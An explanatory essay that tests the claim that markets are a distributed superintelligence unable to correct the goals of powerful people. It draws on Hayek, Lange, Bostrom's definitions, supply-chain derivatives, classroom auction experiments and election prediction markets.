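# Markets as a distributed superintelligence, and whether they can correct the goals of powerful people

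## What does it mean to call a market a superintelligence?

A market is people and firms trading goods, services and assets at prices that their own trades help to set. No one runs a large market economy as a whole, and no one could list everything that has to happen for a city of several million people to have bread, bus tyres and dental fillings next week. Yet most weeks the city has them. Economists have treated this as a feat of information processing since at least the 1940s, and in recent years some writers have classed markets alongside artificial intelligence. The boldest claim is that a market already is a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best human minds across nearly all kinds of thinking. This can be joined to a darker claim, that markets serve whoever holds wealth and office and cannot improve those people's goals.

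Taken apart, the idea contains three claims:

1. Markets are more capable than any person. They solve problems of production and allocation that no individual could solve.
2. Markets serve goals that come from outside them. Buyers, owners and governments bring the wants, and prices only help with the means.
3. Markets cannot correct the goals of powerful people, that is, people whose wealth, voting control of a firm or public office lets them impose large costs on others.

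Each claim needs its own argument, and the claim about correction does not follow from the claim about outside goals. A pocket calculator has no goals of its own either, and it never obstructs its owner's plans. But a market serves many people at once, and when one of them buys something, it becomes more expensive for the rest. So a market with no goals of its own might still obstruct a particular person's plans. Only evidence can show whether markets obstruct the right people often enough to matter.

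The combination of the three claims doesn't seem to come from any single writer. Most of the writers it draws on hold one or two of the claims, and several would object to the word "superintelligence".

### The borrowed vocabulary

The current sense of "superintelligence" owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied the word to any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every human at chess but does nothing else does not qualify. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the three forms he distinguished: a system might think as people do but much faster, think with a quality that people cannot match, or consist of many smaller minds working together. A market would have to take the last form, which Bostrom called a collective superintelligence. This form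 does best at work that splits into parts which many minds can do in parallel.

*Are corporations superintelligent* points out, however, that Bostrom reserved "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than present human groups. By that definition, today's corporations are only collective intelligences, and today's markets presumably are too.

A final goal is something wanted for its own sake. Most people want their children to be safe in this way, whereas they want money as a means to other things. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued for what he named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) explains that "intelligence" here means only skill at finding means to ends, which doesn't guarantee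 wisdom or benevolence. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* likens the thesis to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies only loosely to markets, because he was writing about possible artificial agents with final goals, and a market arguably has none. By analogy, though, a market's great skill at supplying what people ask for is no evidence that they are asking for anything good. The thesis also concerns which goals a capable system could have, not whether it could change someone else's, so it gives little support to the claim that markets can correct the goals of powerful people.

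Alignment is agreement between a system's objective and what the people it affects want or value. An objective here means the quantity that a process increases, whether or not anyone chose it, since it is a stretch to say that a market "pursues" something. Alignment is relative to particular people, so a market could be very well aligned with a man who is buying up a valley and badly aligned with everyone who lives there.

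### Four meanings of correction

Suppose a ruler is planning a war. Four different events could end the plan, and in ordinary speech any of them might count as correcting him.

A ruler who wants a war might learn that it will fail. This corrects his belief but doesn't change his goal, so if his generals come back in a year with a better plan, he will go to war. Or he might find that he can't borrow the money. He may be as keen and confident as ever, but the war has become costly or impossible, at least until he finds another way to pay for it.

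The ruler may also stop wanting the war. If he wanted conquest for its own sake and no longer does, his final goal has changed. But if he wanted the war because he thought it would make him popular, and drops it on learning that his subjects hate the idea, he has only corrected a belief about means. He loves popularity as much as before. The remaining possibility is that he loses office. He may then still have the goal but be unable to act on it, and his successor may share it.

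It is easy to imagine a market bringing about some of these. If the price of the government's bonds (its tradable debts) fell, the ruler could learn that lenders expect a disaster, and he would have to offer more interest on new loans. A market could also cost him his office, but less directly, perhaps through a slump that turned his supporters against him. It is much harder to say how a bond price would change what he wants for its own sake.

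Read literally, the claim that markets cannot correct the *goals* of the powerful is only about final goals. It is easily confused with the much stronger claim that markets cannot stop the powerful from doing what they like. A ruler who gave up a war because nobody would lend to him would be a counterexample to the stronger claim, but not to the literal one.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest text in this line, Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), attacks central planning by arguing that no one person ever has all the facts an economy depends on. Those facts are scattered among people who know about an idle machine, a surplus stock or a half-empty ship. Prices condense them into numbers that other people can act on, producing the solution that a single mind might have reached with all the information. Hayek thought it "more than a metaphor" to call the price system a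 kind of machinery, or a system of telecommunications. He also called it a "marvel", and in a passage that Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* quotes, he explained that he chose the word to shock readers out of their complacency about it.

This is a strong form of the claim about capability, since Hayek compares the market with an imaginary all-knowing mind, not just with the cleverest real person, though he allowed that the adjustments are probably never perfect. He also makes the claim about outside goals, almost in passing, when he describes the problem as using resources well for ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". But Hayek did not call the market intelligent. He was arguing about whether one authority or many separate people should do the planning, not about whether prices could restrain a bad ruler.

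The Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange took the comparison with a machine much more literally. Hayek and Lionel Robbins had argued that a socialist economy could never in practice solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that determine a consistent set of prices. Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that planners could find the prices by trial and error. They could start from arbitrary prices, then keep raising the price of anything in shortage and lowering the price of anything in surplus. Later, in "The Computer and the Market", he thought even this was unnecessary because a computer would solve the equations in less than a second. The market now looked to him like "a computing device of the preelectronic age".

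Lange's essay appeared in 1967. Kowalik (2018) lists it under that year, in a Cambridge volume of essays for the economist Maurice Dobb, and the date fits Lange's remark that his earlier articles were not quite thirty years old. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* wrongly dates the essay to 1969, but makes a serious main objection, that Lange treated the market as a way of processing knowledge people already had, when competition also creates knowledge.

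Lange thought the market was slow and prone to swings as a computing device, and he doubted that it always reached a solution, though he thought it had a broader working capacity than any computer of his day. He wanted planners to take over long-term investment entirely. They would choose an objective function, a formula for the quantity to maximise, such as the growth of national income over some period. They would then use it to calculate shadow prices. The shadow price of a scarce input is the amount that one more unit of it would add to the objective. In Lange's scheme, planners set the goal explicitly from outside the calculation, and he did not discuss what would happen if they chose badly.

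Hayek and Lange, who disagreed about nearly everything else in economic policy, both saw the market as a way of solving problems too big for one person, but neither called it a mind.

Later writers have come closer to doing that, usually because they were thinking about machine learning and wanted something older to compare it with. The most systematic of them is Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. His *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) treats all three as inventions that process information faster, in larger quantities and more accurately than humans can. They do this by discarding most information about the world. A computer takes in only bits, a government office only the boxes ticked on a form, and a market only prices. They then produce patterns without explaining what causes them. A market reaches a price for wheat, an hour of labour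 or a Rembrandt in the same way, without understanding what drives the price. Danzig calls this "mindless and purposeless", a phrase he borrows from the political scientist Charles Lindblom.

Danzig gives the superintelligence claim only weak support, despite his title. He calls markets tools, and argues that they are better than people at finding correlations in large amounts of data but leave conceptual thought to humans. He also denies that markets are as neutral as their enthusiasts suppose. They carry values that nobody may have consciously put there, and governments have repeatedly regulated them to reset those values. In those cases auditors, inspectors and judges correct the market, whereas the question here is whether a market could correct the people in charge.

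The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi deny that markets are intelligent at all. Shalizi argued more than a decade ago that the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence is supposed to overtake humanity and transform everything, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, which brought two inhuman information processors, the self-regulating market and the bureaucracy. Farrell (2023) built on this in *Shoggoths amongst us*, comparing markets, bureaucracies and democracies to the shapeless servant-monsters of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. But he concluded that none of these systems is "actually intelligent" or able to make choices on its own behalf. The writer Francis Spufford had remarked that many people cannot resist describing markets as giant reasoning machines, and Farrell answered that those people are wrong.

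Part of this account complicates the claim that markets simply serve goals from outside. Shalizi wrote that the market and the bureaucracy have no human purpose, but do have "an implacable drive" to expand and to pull more of the world into their workings. Farrell likewise describes collective tendencies that nobody can easily trace to the desires of particular people. If they are right, the wants may all come from people while what grows is something none of them asked for. Outside goals then explain only part of what markets do, and we need the idea of an objective that no one chose to explain the rest.

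In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and colleagues (2025) describe a price as a lossy summary, useful because it leaves things out. They argue that markets and other social technologies would have nothing to work on without people's ability to revise their beliefs and design new goals. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi define a social technology as a systematic means of reorganising relationships among human beings. They add that markets and bureaucracies lack anything one could reasonably call intentionality, and that they often look monstrous to people disadvantaged by the power relations they create. The economist Brad DeLong calls much the same set of institutions "slow-AI". In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, he says that markets are neither omniscient nor benevolent,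 and can be efficient in a narrow technical sense while being a social catastrophe.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on 19 November 2025 that superintelligence is "already all around us" and has been for thousands of years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. His examples were corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which have capabilities that humans lack on their own. This is a much lower bar than Bostrom's because it compares the system with a single person. The list as the Gazette quotes it omits markets, which is odd given that Weyl co-wrote *Radical Markets*, but the omission is little evidence of what he thinks about them. Weyl went on to say that a system should monitor its own functioning and respond to new information by some internal logic, and a market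 might well meet that standard.

Weyl's picture is also hopeful. He compared superintelligence to the Gaia hypothesis, in which living things and their environment form one self-regulating whole, and he worried most about digital systems that lose touch with human feedback. To explain common knowledge (what everyone knows that everyone knows), he told the story of the emperor's new clothes, in which all the onlookers can see that the emperor is naked, but only a child's laugh makes it public. That story is about correcting a powerful man, and prices play no part in it.

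The claim that markets can correct the goals of powerful people has the least precedent in earlier writing, though two remarks come near it. Farrell reports that Hayek admitted, and even celebrated, that markets are incapable of justice and cannot care whether they crush the powerless. Farrell and colleagues observe that people had to fight for the institutions that tempered markets, such as deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Both remarks are about what markets do to ordinary people, and neither settles what markets do to rulers and owners. For example, a lender can refuse a ruler a loan without having any view about justice. An older tradition, *doux commerce* or gentle commerce, is more hopeful about the effects of markets. Farrell and colleagues cite a version of it from John Stuart Mill, who thought that trade would expose people to other forms of life and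 soften their impulses to conflict.

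## How do prices coordinate knowledge that no one person has?

Hayek's argument for the price system, which he illustrated with an example about tin, depends on how little each person needs to know to act sensibly. Later writers have restated parts of it mathematically and tested others in the laboratory, and some parts are much better supported than others.

### A shortage of tin

Suppose a large tin mine closes. Its customers bid against other users for the remaining tin, and the price rises. A canning firm on another continent sees the higher price and starts packing some of its fruit in glass. Nobody at the firm has to know about the mine. They would have done the same if the price had risen because someone found a profitable new use for tin, and Hayek thought it "very significant" that the cause makes no difference.

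The adjustment then spreads. Firms that stop using tin buy more of its substitutes, which become more expensive, so the users of those materials look for substitutes in turn. Things made of tin also cost more, so their buyers cut back. Tens of thousands of people may use less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why. Each sees only a small part of the economy, but these parts overlap enough for the information to pass between them.

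A higher price also affects some uses of tin more than others. The canning firm can easily switch to glass, so a small rise is enough to make it switch, while a solder maker with no good alternative keeps buying. The solder maker's customers may also be richer, which is a separate problem. Each firm knows its own alternatives, and nobody has to collect that knowledge. Hayek doubted that anyone could, because statistics sent to a central office lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may decide what a particular factory should do.

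Hayek claimed that people "move in the right direction", not that they would cut their use of tin by exactly the right amount. He conceded that the system works less well when prices are slow to change.

### Prices and derivatives

To find the right amount of tin, someone would have to know how much each unit adds to the things people ultimately want. Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the facts would need to assign each scarce resource a number showing its importance. It could then check these numbers after each small change instead of reworking the whole plan.

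The natural candidate for that number is the derivative of output with respect to an input, which is the extra output per extra unit of input when the increase is very small. If 0.01 more units of gas let a factory make 0.002 more boxes, the derivative of boxes with respect to gas is about 0.2.

John Wentworth, in *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop*, showed that competitive prices along a supply chain are derivatives of this kind, and that they match the ones backpropagation would compute. Backpropagation is part of the standard method for training neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple calculations. Improving such a program requires knowing how strongly each step affects the final result. Backpropagation calculates this by working back from the result one step at a time, multiplying the effects of the steps together. In a supply chain,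 for example, if an extra unit of plastic makes 0.625 more boxes, and an extra unit of ethylene makes 0.64 more units of plastic, then an extra unit of ethylene makes 0.64 × 0.625 = 0.4 more boxes.

Wentworth imagined three companies. One turns natural gas into ethylene, another turns ethylene into plastic, and the last moulds the plastic into food boxes. The formulas in his post happen to give a negative number of boxes, but the result doesn't depend on them. Here are some that behave better, where x is the amount of gas:

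- ethylene: a = 10√x
- plastic: b = 0.64a
- boxes: c = 10√b

So 100 units of gas make 100 units of ethylene, which make 64 units of plastic, which make 80 boxes. Suppose boxes sell for $1 each and every company is too small to affect any price.

The box maker buys more plastic for as long as another unit brings in more than it costs. At 64 units, one more would add about 0.625 boxes, so it stops there only if plastic costs $0.625 a unit. At that price it takes in $80, spends $40 on plastic and keeps $40. With 49 or 81 units, it would keep only about $39.38.

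The plastic maker turns each unit of ethylene into 0.64 units of plastic, worth $0.40 in total, so ethylene must cost $0.40. At a lower price, the plastic maker would want as much as it could get, and at a higher price it would want none. One more unit of gas would add about half a unit of ethylene, so gas must cost $0.20.

We can also treat the whole chain as one long formula. Its derivative with respect to gas is 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.625 = 0.2 boxes. A box is worth $1, so this comes to $0.20, which is the price of gas. Yet each company needed to know only its own recipe and the prices of its inputs and output.

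Something like the tin shortage can happen in this chain too. Suppose the supply of gas falls from 100 units to 6.25, while boxes still sell for $1:

| Good | Amount before | Price before | Amount after | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 100 | $0.20 | 6.25 | $1.60 |
| Ethylene | 100 | $0.40 | 25 | $0.80 |
| Plastic | 64 | $0.625 | 16 | $1.25 |
| Boxes | 80 | $1.00 | 40 | $1.00 |

The box maker sees only that the price of plastic has doubled. It cuts its purchases from 64 units to 16, which is exactly how much plastic the economy can still make, and it may never hear that gas is scarce. Hayek claimed only that prices move people in the right direction, but the box maker also moves by the right amount.

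The calculation is more precise because it also assumes that the market is already at equilibrium, meaning that buyers want to buy exactly as much as sellers want to sell at the going prices. It shows which prices would balance the chain before and after the shortage, but not how the companies get from one set of prices to the other. Wentworth adds, without deriving it, that a market out of equilibrium behaves like an unusual form of gradient descent, which takes many small steps in whichever direction looks better locally.

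Real supply chains also branch and rejoin. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, extend the result to markets with many goods, where a firm that can predict its output prices can use the same rule to decide what to offer for its inputs. But they assume that some procedure for finding equilibrium prices exists.

### How a planner could recognise the best plan

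In the chain, gas had only one use. A scarce input usually has several, and someone has to choose between them. The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich studied this problem in 1939, and McAllester (2026) restates his theorem in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*. That paper is about an economy with no human workers, but the theorem holds whoever does the work.

The model contains many processes, each with a fixed recipe of inputs and outputs, which can run at any rate. Consumers buy some goods at market prices. Other goods, such as engines that go only into cars, never reach consumers and so have no consumer price. The aim is to maximise the total value of what consumers get, at those market prices. Kantorovich's theorem says that a plan is optimal, in the sense that no small feasible change would improve it, if and only if someone could assign shadow prices to the goods that consumers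 never buy so that

- every process in use exactly breaks even, and
- no idle process would make a profit.

In a hypothetical bakery district with 100 sacks of flour, one sack makes a batch of bread worth $3, and two sacks make a cake worth $5. The best plan is to make only bread, because a sack earns $3 as bread and $2.50 as cake. The shadow price of flour is then $3. At that price bread breaks even, while a cake would use $6 of flour to earn $5. If the price of a cake rises to $7, cake becomes profitable at that flour price, so the plan is no longer the best one. A baker could notice this from the prices of flour and cake, without knowing how many sacks there are or what anyone else does with them.

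In Wentworth's chain, the box maker makes a $40 profit and the ethylene maker makes $20, because their returns diminish as they grow. In Kantorovich's model, by contrast, doubling every input doubles the output, so a profitable process would keep expanding until it ran short of an input, and that input's shadow price would rise until the profit was gone.

McAllester concludes that central optimisation is essentially equivalent to a free market of agents pursuing profit. That is a little too strong, because the theorem doesn't show that profit-seeking firms will find the right shadow prices. It gives a test for the best plan that anyone who already has those prices can apply locally. McAllester says that his result covers only a static, linear model, and that a real economy would have to move towards the optimum through a period of profits and losses. He also sets aside the greater "voting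 power" that the objective gives rich buyers.

Hayek would have objected to the more basic assumption that a planner can know every recipe, since that would include most of the knowledge he thought no planner could have. He complained that economists who start from complete knowledge "assume the problem away".

### Markets in the classroom

The economist Vernon Smith began testing this on his students in 1955. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) describes ten of these experiments. Smith gave each buyer a card showing the most they could pay for a unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card showing the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Anyone could raise a hand and shout an offer to buy or sell, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Economists call this a double auction, because both buyers and sellers name prices. After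 each trading period of five to ten minutes, Smith usually reopened the market with the same cards.

In the first experiment, the cards allowed trades at any price from $0.75 to $3.25. Supply and demand crossed at $2.00, the predicted price, though none of the students could have known that. The average price was $1.80 in the first period and $2.03 in the fifth. The typical gap Smith measured between actual prices and the predicted one fell from 11.8% of the predicted price to 3.5%. A graduate class in economic theory got closer, reaching 0.6% by its fourth period.

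In two of the experiments, prices missed the prediction. In one, every seller's card showed $3.10, so that was the predicted price, but the sellers held out for more and prices settled about 20 cents higher. When Smith later repeated the design with real money, every trade in the third period took place at $3.10. In the other, he let only the sellers name prices, as in an ordinary shop. Some buyers overpaid badly in the first period and refused high offers from then on, and prices stayed below the prediction until Smith let buyers name prices as well. Smith wanted more experiments before drawing a firm conclusion from this one, but it suggests that the rules of trading can matter as much as what the traders want.

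These markets were also easier than real ones. Smith usually kept the cards the same from one period to the next, so the equilibrium price stayed the same. When he raised demand in the graduate class, prices overshot the new equilibrium before returning to it. Smith also thought his results depended on preventing collusion and on making every bid, offer and trade public.

### Traders with no intelligence

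Shyam Sunder and Dan Gode found a way, partly by accident, to test how much the students' own intelligence contributed. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on trading programs, Sunder taught a course on such programs at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls that he first had twelve students, six buyers and six sellers, trade by keyboard in a double auction. In theory, the price should have been between $82 and $86, and prices soon settled in the low eighties. When the students then wrote programs to trade for them, prices started near $100 and took longer to settle.

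Gode and Sunder's students wanted to compete against a program written by their teachers, so the two wrote one with a single line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200. A buyer offered a random price between zero and what the good was worth to it. The program had no memory, didn't learn and had no objective to maximise. When twelve copies traded with each other, prices jumped around more than in the student markets but came close to the predicted equilibrium.

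The bigger surprise was the market's efficiency, the share of the largest possible gain from trade that the traders achieved. It was around 99%, almost the same as for the students. Gode and Sunder suspected a bug and spent months looking for it, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), they concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure.

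Random traders do so well partly because the rules limit the damage from mistakes. Suppose one unit is for sale, and Ann values it at $100 while many other people value it less. Some value is lost whenever one of the others gets it. If they value it at $10, they can't bid above $10, so they rarely beat Ann. If they value it at $95, they beat her often, but each time the loss is only $5. So larger losses happen less often, even though no trader is trying to avoid them.

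Sunder uses a simplified model to calculate how much each market rule contributes to efficiency. Without a price system, expected efficiency can fall towards zero. It is at least 75% if people must honour their bids and the highest bid wins. Letting sellers name prices as well raises the minimum to 81%. Sunder reports that chains of linked markets work in much the same way, though less efficiently when traders hold inventories between markets.

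The result depended on a restriction that kept the program from trading at a loss. When Gode and Sunder removed it, prices looked very different from those in the student market. Sunder regards the restriction as almost indistinguishable from a budget limit that the market imposes. But a market only stops people from spending money they don't have, and someone with $90 can still pay all of it for a coat that is worth $50 to him. In the experiment, each program was given an exact value for the good. Outside the laboratory, finding out what a machine is worth takes intelligence and may take a firm years.

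The details of the auction matter too. In Gode and Sunder's simulation, each trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, so the programs kept drawing new random numbers. LiCalzi and colleagues later found that a market can be highly efficient without cancelling every bid and offer, but that how often traders revise their offers still affects efficiency. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (2009) argues that traders would need more cognitive skill without some of the simplifying assumptions.

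Even so, the experiment is good evidence for a limited version of the claim about capability. A set of rules can produce nearly all the gains from trade in a simple market, even when no trader knows how to do so. Most of the intelligence, if that is the right word, then belongs to the auction. But that intelligence is limited to moving goods from people who can supply them cheaply to people who value them highly, and the efficiency figure doesn't measure who gets the gains.

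### When prices don't settle

A whole economy is harder to analyze than one auction, because a change in one price affects people's incomes and their demand for everything else. Economists often imagine an auctioneer who adjusts prices by trial and error, as Lange wanted his planners to do, and allows no trade until supply equals demand in every market.

Supply and demand may balance across all markets at more than one set of prices. For example, workers might choose shorter hours when wages rise, because they can afford more leisure. The same workers and employers could then settle at a low wage with long hours or at a high wage with short ones. In standard theory both outcomes are efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Prices coordinate people in both cases, but something else, perhaps history, has to determine which outcome they get.

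Nor do prices always reach a balance. Herbert Scarf published a famous example in 1960, in which three people own one good each. Each person wants his own good together with one of the others, in equal amounts, like left and right shoes, and the wants run in a circle. The market balances when all three prices are equal. But if prices start anywhere else, the auctioneer's adjustments send them round in a loop forever. (Sunder blames strategic behaviour for Scarf's result, which looks like a slip, since Scarf's traders take prices as given.)

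Simple price adjustment fails to converge in Scarf's example because people want the goods together. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that it converges when goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one never reduces the demand for another. Tin and glass packaging are gross substitutes, unlike left and right shoes. Hayek's example was therefore a favourable case, since news of the shortage travels mainly from substitute to substitute.

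Even when an equilibrium exists, finding it may take too long. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe the computation as often intractable, meaning roughly that in the hardest cases the work grows too fast with the size of the economy for any realistic computer to finish. Kantorovich's problem is much easier if the prices of final goods are fixed, and computers routinely solve large versions of it. Finding an equilibrium is harder because incomes and wants change with prices.

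This result counts against any claim that markets always solve the equations of a whole economy, because people trading with one another are unlikely to manage a calculation that no computer could. It doesn't help the planner either, since Lange's computer would face the same equations. The result is about the hardest cases, so real economies might be easier. It also doesn't undermine Hayek's more modest claim, because people can respond sensibly to a tin shortage even in an economy that never reaches equilibrium.

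A faster computer also wouldn't answer the objection that competition creates knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, Hayek held a version of this objection because he thought trading creates prices and doesn't just reveal them. A shopper who thinks a kettle is too expensive might wait for the price to fall, see other people buying it, and realise that she would rather pay than go without. Until then, she had no top price for a computer to collect. The objection is persuasive for new products and changing tastes, but less so for facts such as how much gas a chemical plant needs, which engineers can measure before anyone trades.

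### New conditions without feedback

*A market is a neural network* takes the comparison with machine learning further than Wentworth did, treating firms as the nodes of a network and consumers' money as the signal that flows back through it. A reader objected in the comments that backpropagation is only one stage of how a network learns. A trained network can label a photograph it has never seen without being given the answer, but the reader had seen no evidence that a market could estimate the right quantity of something under entirely new conditions without feedback.

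The essayist replied that markets are always in training, adapt to new inputs, and probably forget old data quickly. That concedes much of the objection, because adapting to new conditions usually means waiting to see what people buy.

The mathematics supports the same conclusion. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly each part influences the next, and training changes those weights. But the price of ethylene is a derivative with respect to an amount of ethylene, and knowing it doesn't change anyone's recipe. Any lasting learning in the supply chain comes from a company finding a better way to make plastic.

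Wealth might serve as the weights instead. In one design by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, programs bid for the right to act. The winner pays the previous holder, collects whatever reward its action earns, and then sells the right to the next bidder. Programs that bid and act well grow richer, so they can win more often. The paper proves that such a market can do the same calculation as a standard type of neural network. But the proof gives money to the right programs from the start, so it doesn't show that trading would have made them rich.

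Real markets sometimes respond to things that haven't happened yet. A trader who expects a drought can buy wheat today, which raises the price before the harvest fails. The trader does the generalising herself, and everyone else learns of her forecast through the price.

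## Does a market pass the usual tests of superintelligence?

A superintelligence would have to beat the best human minds at nearly everything, so a market doesn't qualify just by supplying a city with bread. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, tested companies against this standard. He asked how fast a firm can think, how accurate its beliefs are, how well it chooses strategies, whether it has a single purpose, and whether it can make itself smarter. Some of the answers are different for a market, because it contains thousands of firms that compete with one another and can go bankrupt.

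### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Yudkowsky thinks firms are strongly superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing, for example, can design a far better passenger jet than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have hired the strongest player available, and thousands of extra staff would have added very little. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a single game against a team of people around the world who voted on their moves online.

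AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity. One reader replied that many ordinary minds, if organised cleverly enough, might act as one much greater mind. That is possible, but nobody has shown how to do it for a problem like Einstein's.

A group can always collect everyone's ideas and use the best one, but the best idea improves slowly as the group grows. Suppose the quality of people's ideas varies as IQ scores do, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best of 100 independent ideas will score about 138 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 158. Making the group a hundred times larger therefore adds only 20 points, and someone still has to recognise which idea is best.

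Here a market has an advantage over a firm, because an idea doesn't depend on one group of managers seeing that it is good. An inventor turned away by nine investors can still go to a tenth, and customers then learn whether the product works by using it. This is a good way to find ideas that most people wrongly think are bad, as long as failures do little harm, so it works much better for restaurants than for peace treaties.

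Most of a market's breadth comes from the people and machines in it. Markets are now superhuman at chess, for example, only in the sense that anyone can buy a program that would beat Kasparov. The skill is in the program, and trading just delivers it. Trading itself adds something narrower, mainly a way to divide work and move goods to those who will pay most for them.

### Speed

Firms don't think faster than their staff. AISafety.info notes that no number of people could write an operating system in a minute. But market prices can respond to news faster than surveys of experts do. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) studies Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on public events. Before the Federal Reserve's July 2025 meeting, the chance of an interest rate cut implied by Kalshi's prices rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors, then fell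 when a jobs report came out stronger than expected. The New York Fed surveys professional forecasters only every six weeks.

Still, only the price moves that quickly. Copper can become more expensive in a second, but a new copper mine takes years.

### Can anyone beat the price?

Yudkowsky calls a forecaster epistemically efficient, relative to people, if people can't find systematic errors in its forecasts. Firms fail this test because their managers often believe things that outsiders can see are wrong. But he says the share prices of large firms pass it, and that a firm's share price often falls after the firm does something stupid. He suspects the reason few companies let their staff bet on company projects is that the forecasts would embarrass overconfident managers.

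However, share prices can't pass the test perfectly, as Grossman and Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Finding out what a company is worth costs money. If its share price already reflected everything research could reveal, nobody could earn that money back, so nobody would do the research. But then the price would reflect no research, and someone could profit by doing some.

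In their model, the return on a risky asset is the sum of two parts, θ and ε. Anyone can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who know that θ is high buy more of the asset, which raises the price, so everyone else can learn something about θ without paying. They can't learn all of it, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price might only mean that supply is low.

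As more traders pay for information, the price becomes more informative and there is less to gain from paying. The market settles when paying and not paying are equally attractive. If some traders pay and others don't, then at that point

Var(return | price) = e^(2ac) × Var(return | θ)

where Var is the variance, a measure of uncertainty, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.05, for example, someone who knows only the price faces about 10.5% more variance than someone who paid. The gap shrinks towards nothing as information gets cheaper. More random variation in supply leaves the gap unchanged, because it makes research more profitable and so more traders pay for it.

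Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". They worked it out for one example and could not prove it in general, but the basic argument doesn't depend on the example's details. The argument also suggests that prices are unlikely to be much more accurate than the best human forecasters, since prices stay accurate only if those forecasters can earn a living by correcting them.

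### Elections and interest rates

Market accuracy is easiest to check in prediction markets, because the outcomes eventually become known. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people often read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared market prices with poll-based models of the 2024 US elections, using trading data supplied by Kalshi. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The last column below converts each score into the constant probability of a Donald Trump win that would have given the same score.

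| Forecaster, national race | Brier score | Equivalent chance of a Trump win |
|---|---|---|
| Four markets without a low betting cap | 0.166 to 0.185 | 57% to 59% |
| PredictIt, a market capped at $850 per contract | 0.219 | 53% |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | 51% |
| FiveThirtyEight and The Economist | 0.252 | 50% |

So the markets beat the models in the national race only by giving Trump a somewhat under 60% chance when the models gave him 50%. *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* shows that this is weak evidence. Its author had been 90% confident that the forecasters at 50% were right and the market at 60% was wrong. Trump's win lowered those odds only from nine to one to 7.5 to one, or about 88%.

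Kalshi also beat the poll-based models in all seven battleground states and in a group of nineteen Senate races. These are fewer independent tests than they seem, because polls tend to miss in the same direction across many states. In twenty-four House districts, FiveThirtyEight's model did better, scoring 0.192 against Kalshi's 0.241. Kalshi's contracts on those districts had opened only six days before the election and attracted less than $250,000 in total.

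Crane and Strumpf conclude that a small group of traders betting for profit made Kalshi's election prices accurate. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the politics of their home areas had no bearing on which side they took. If Crane and Strumpf are right, the market became accurate more by giving the most weight to a few good traders than by combining the judgments of many people.

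The political scientists Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Prediction Markets?*, which covers more than 2,500 markets in the last five weeks of the same campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets beat chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. Part of the gap comes from niche bets, such as whether a candidate will use a particular word in a speech, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025). After allowing for these bets, Kalshi and Polymarket were about equally accurate, and PredictIt was still better. Markets with more trading were no more accurate.

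Clinton and Huang also found easy profits that nobody had taken. A contract on Harris and a contract on Trump should together have cost $1. On 62 of the 65 days before the election they didn't, so a trader could in principle have made money whoever won. This is consistent with Crane and Strumpf, because a price can be a better forecast than any published model and still be inconsistent with other prices. PredictIt's performance is harder to reconcile, since it did worse than Kalshi in the national race but better in Clinton and Huang's count. The two studies used different measures and sets of contracts, which may explain the discrepancy.

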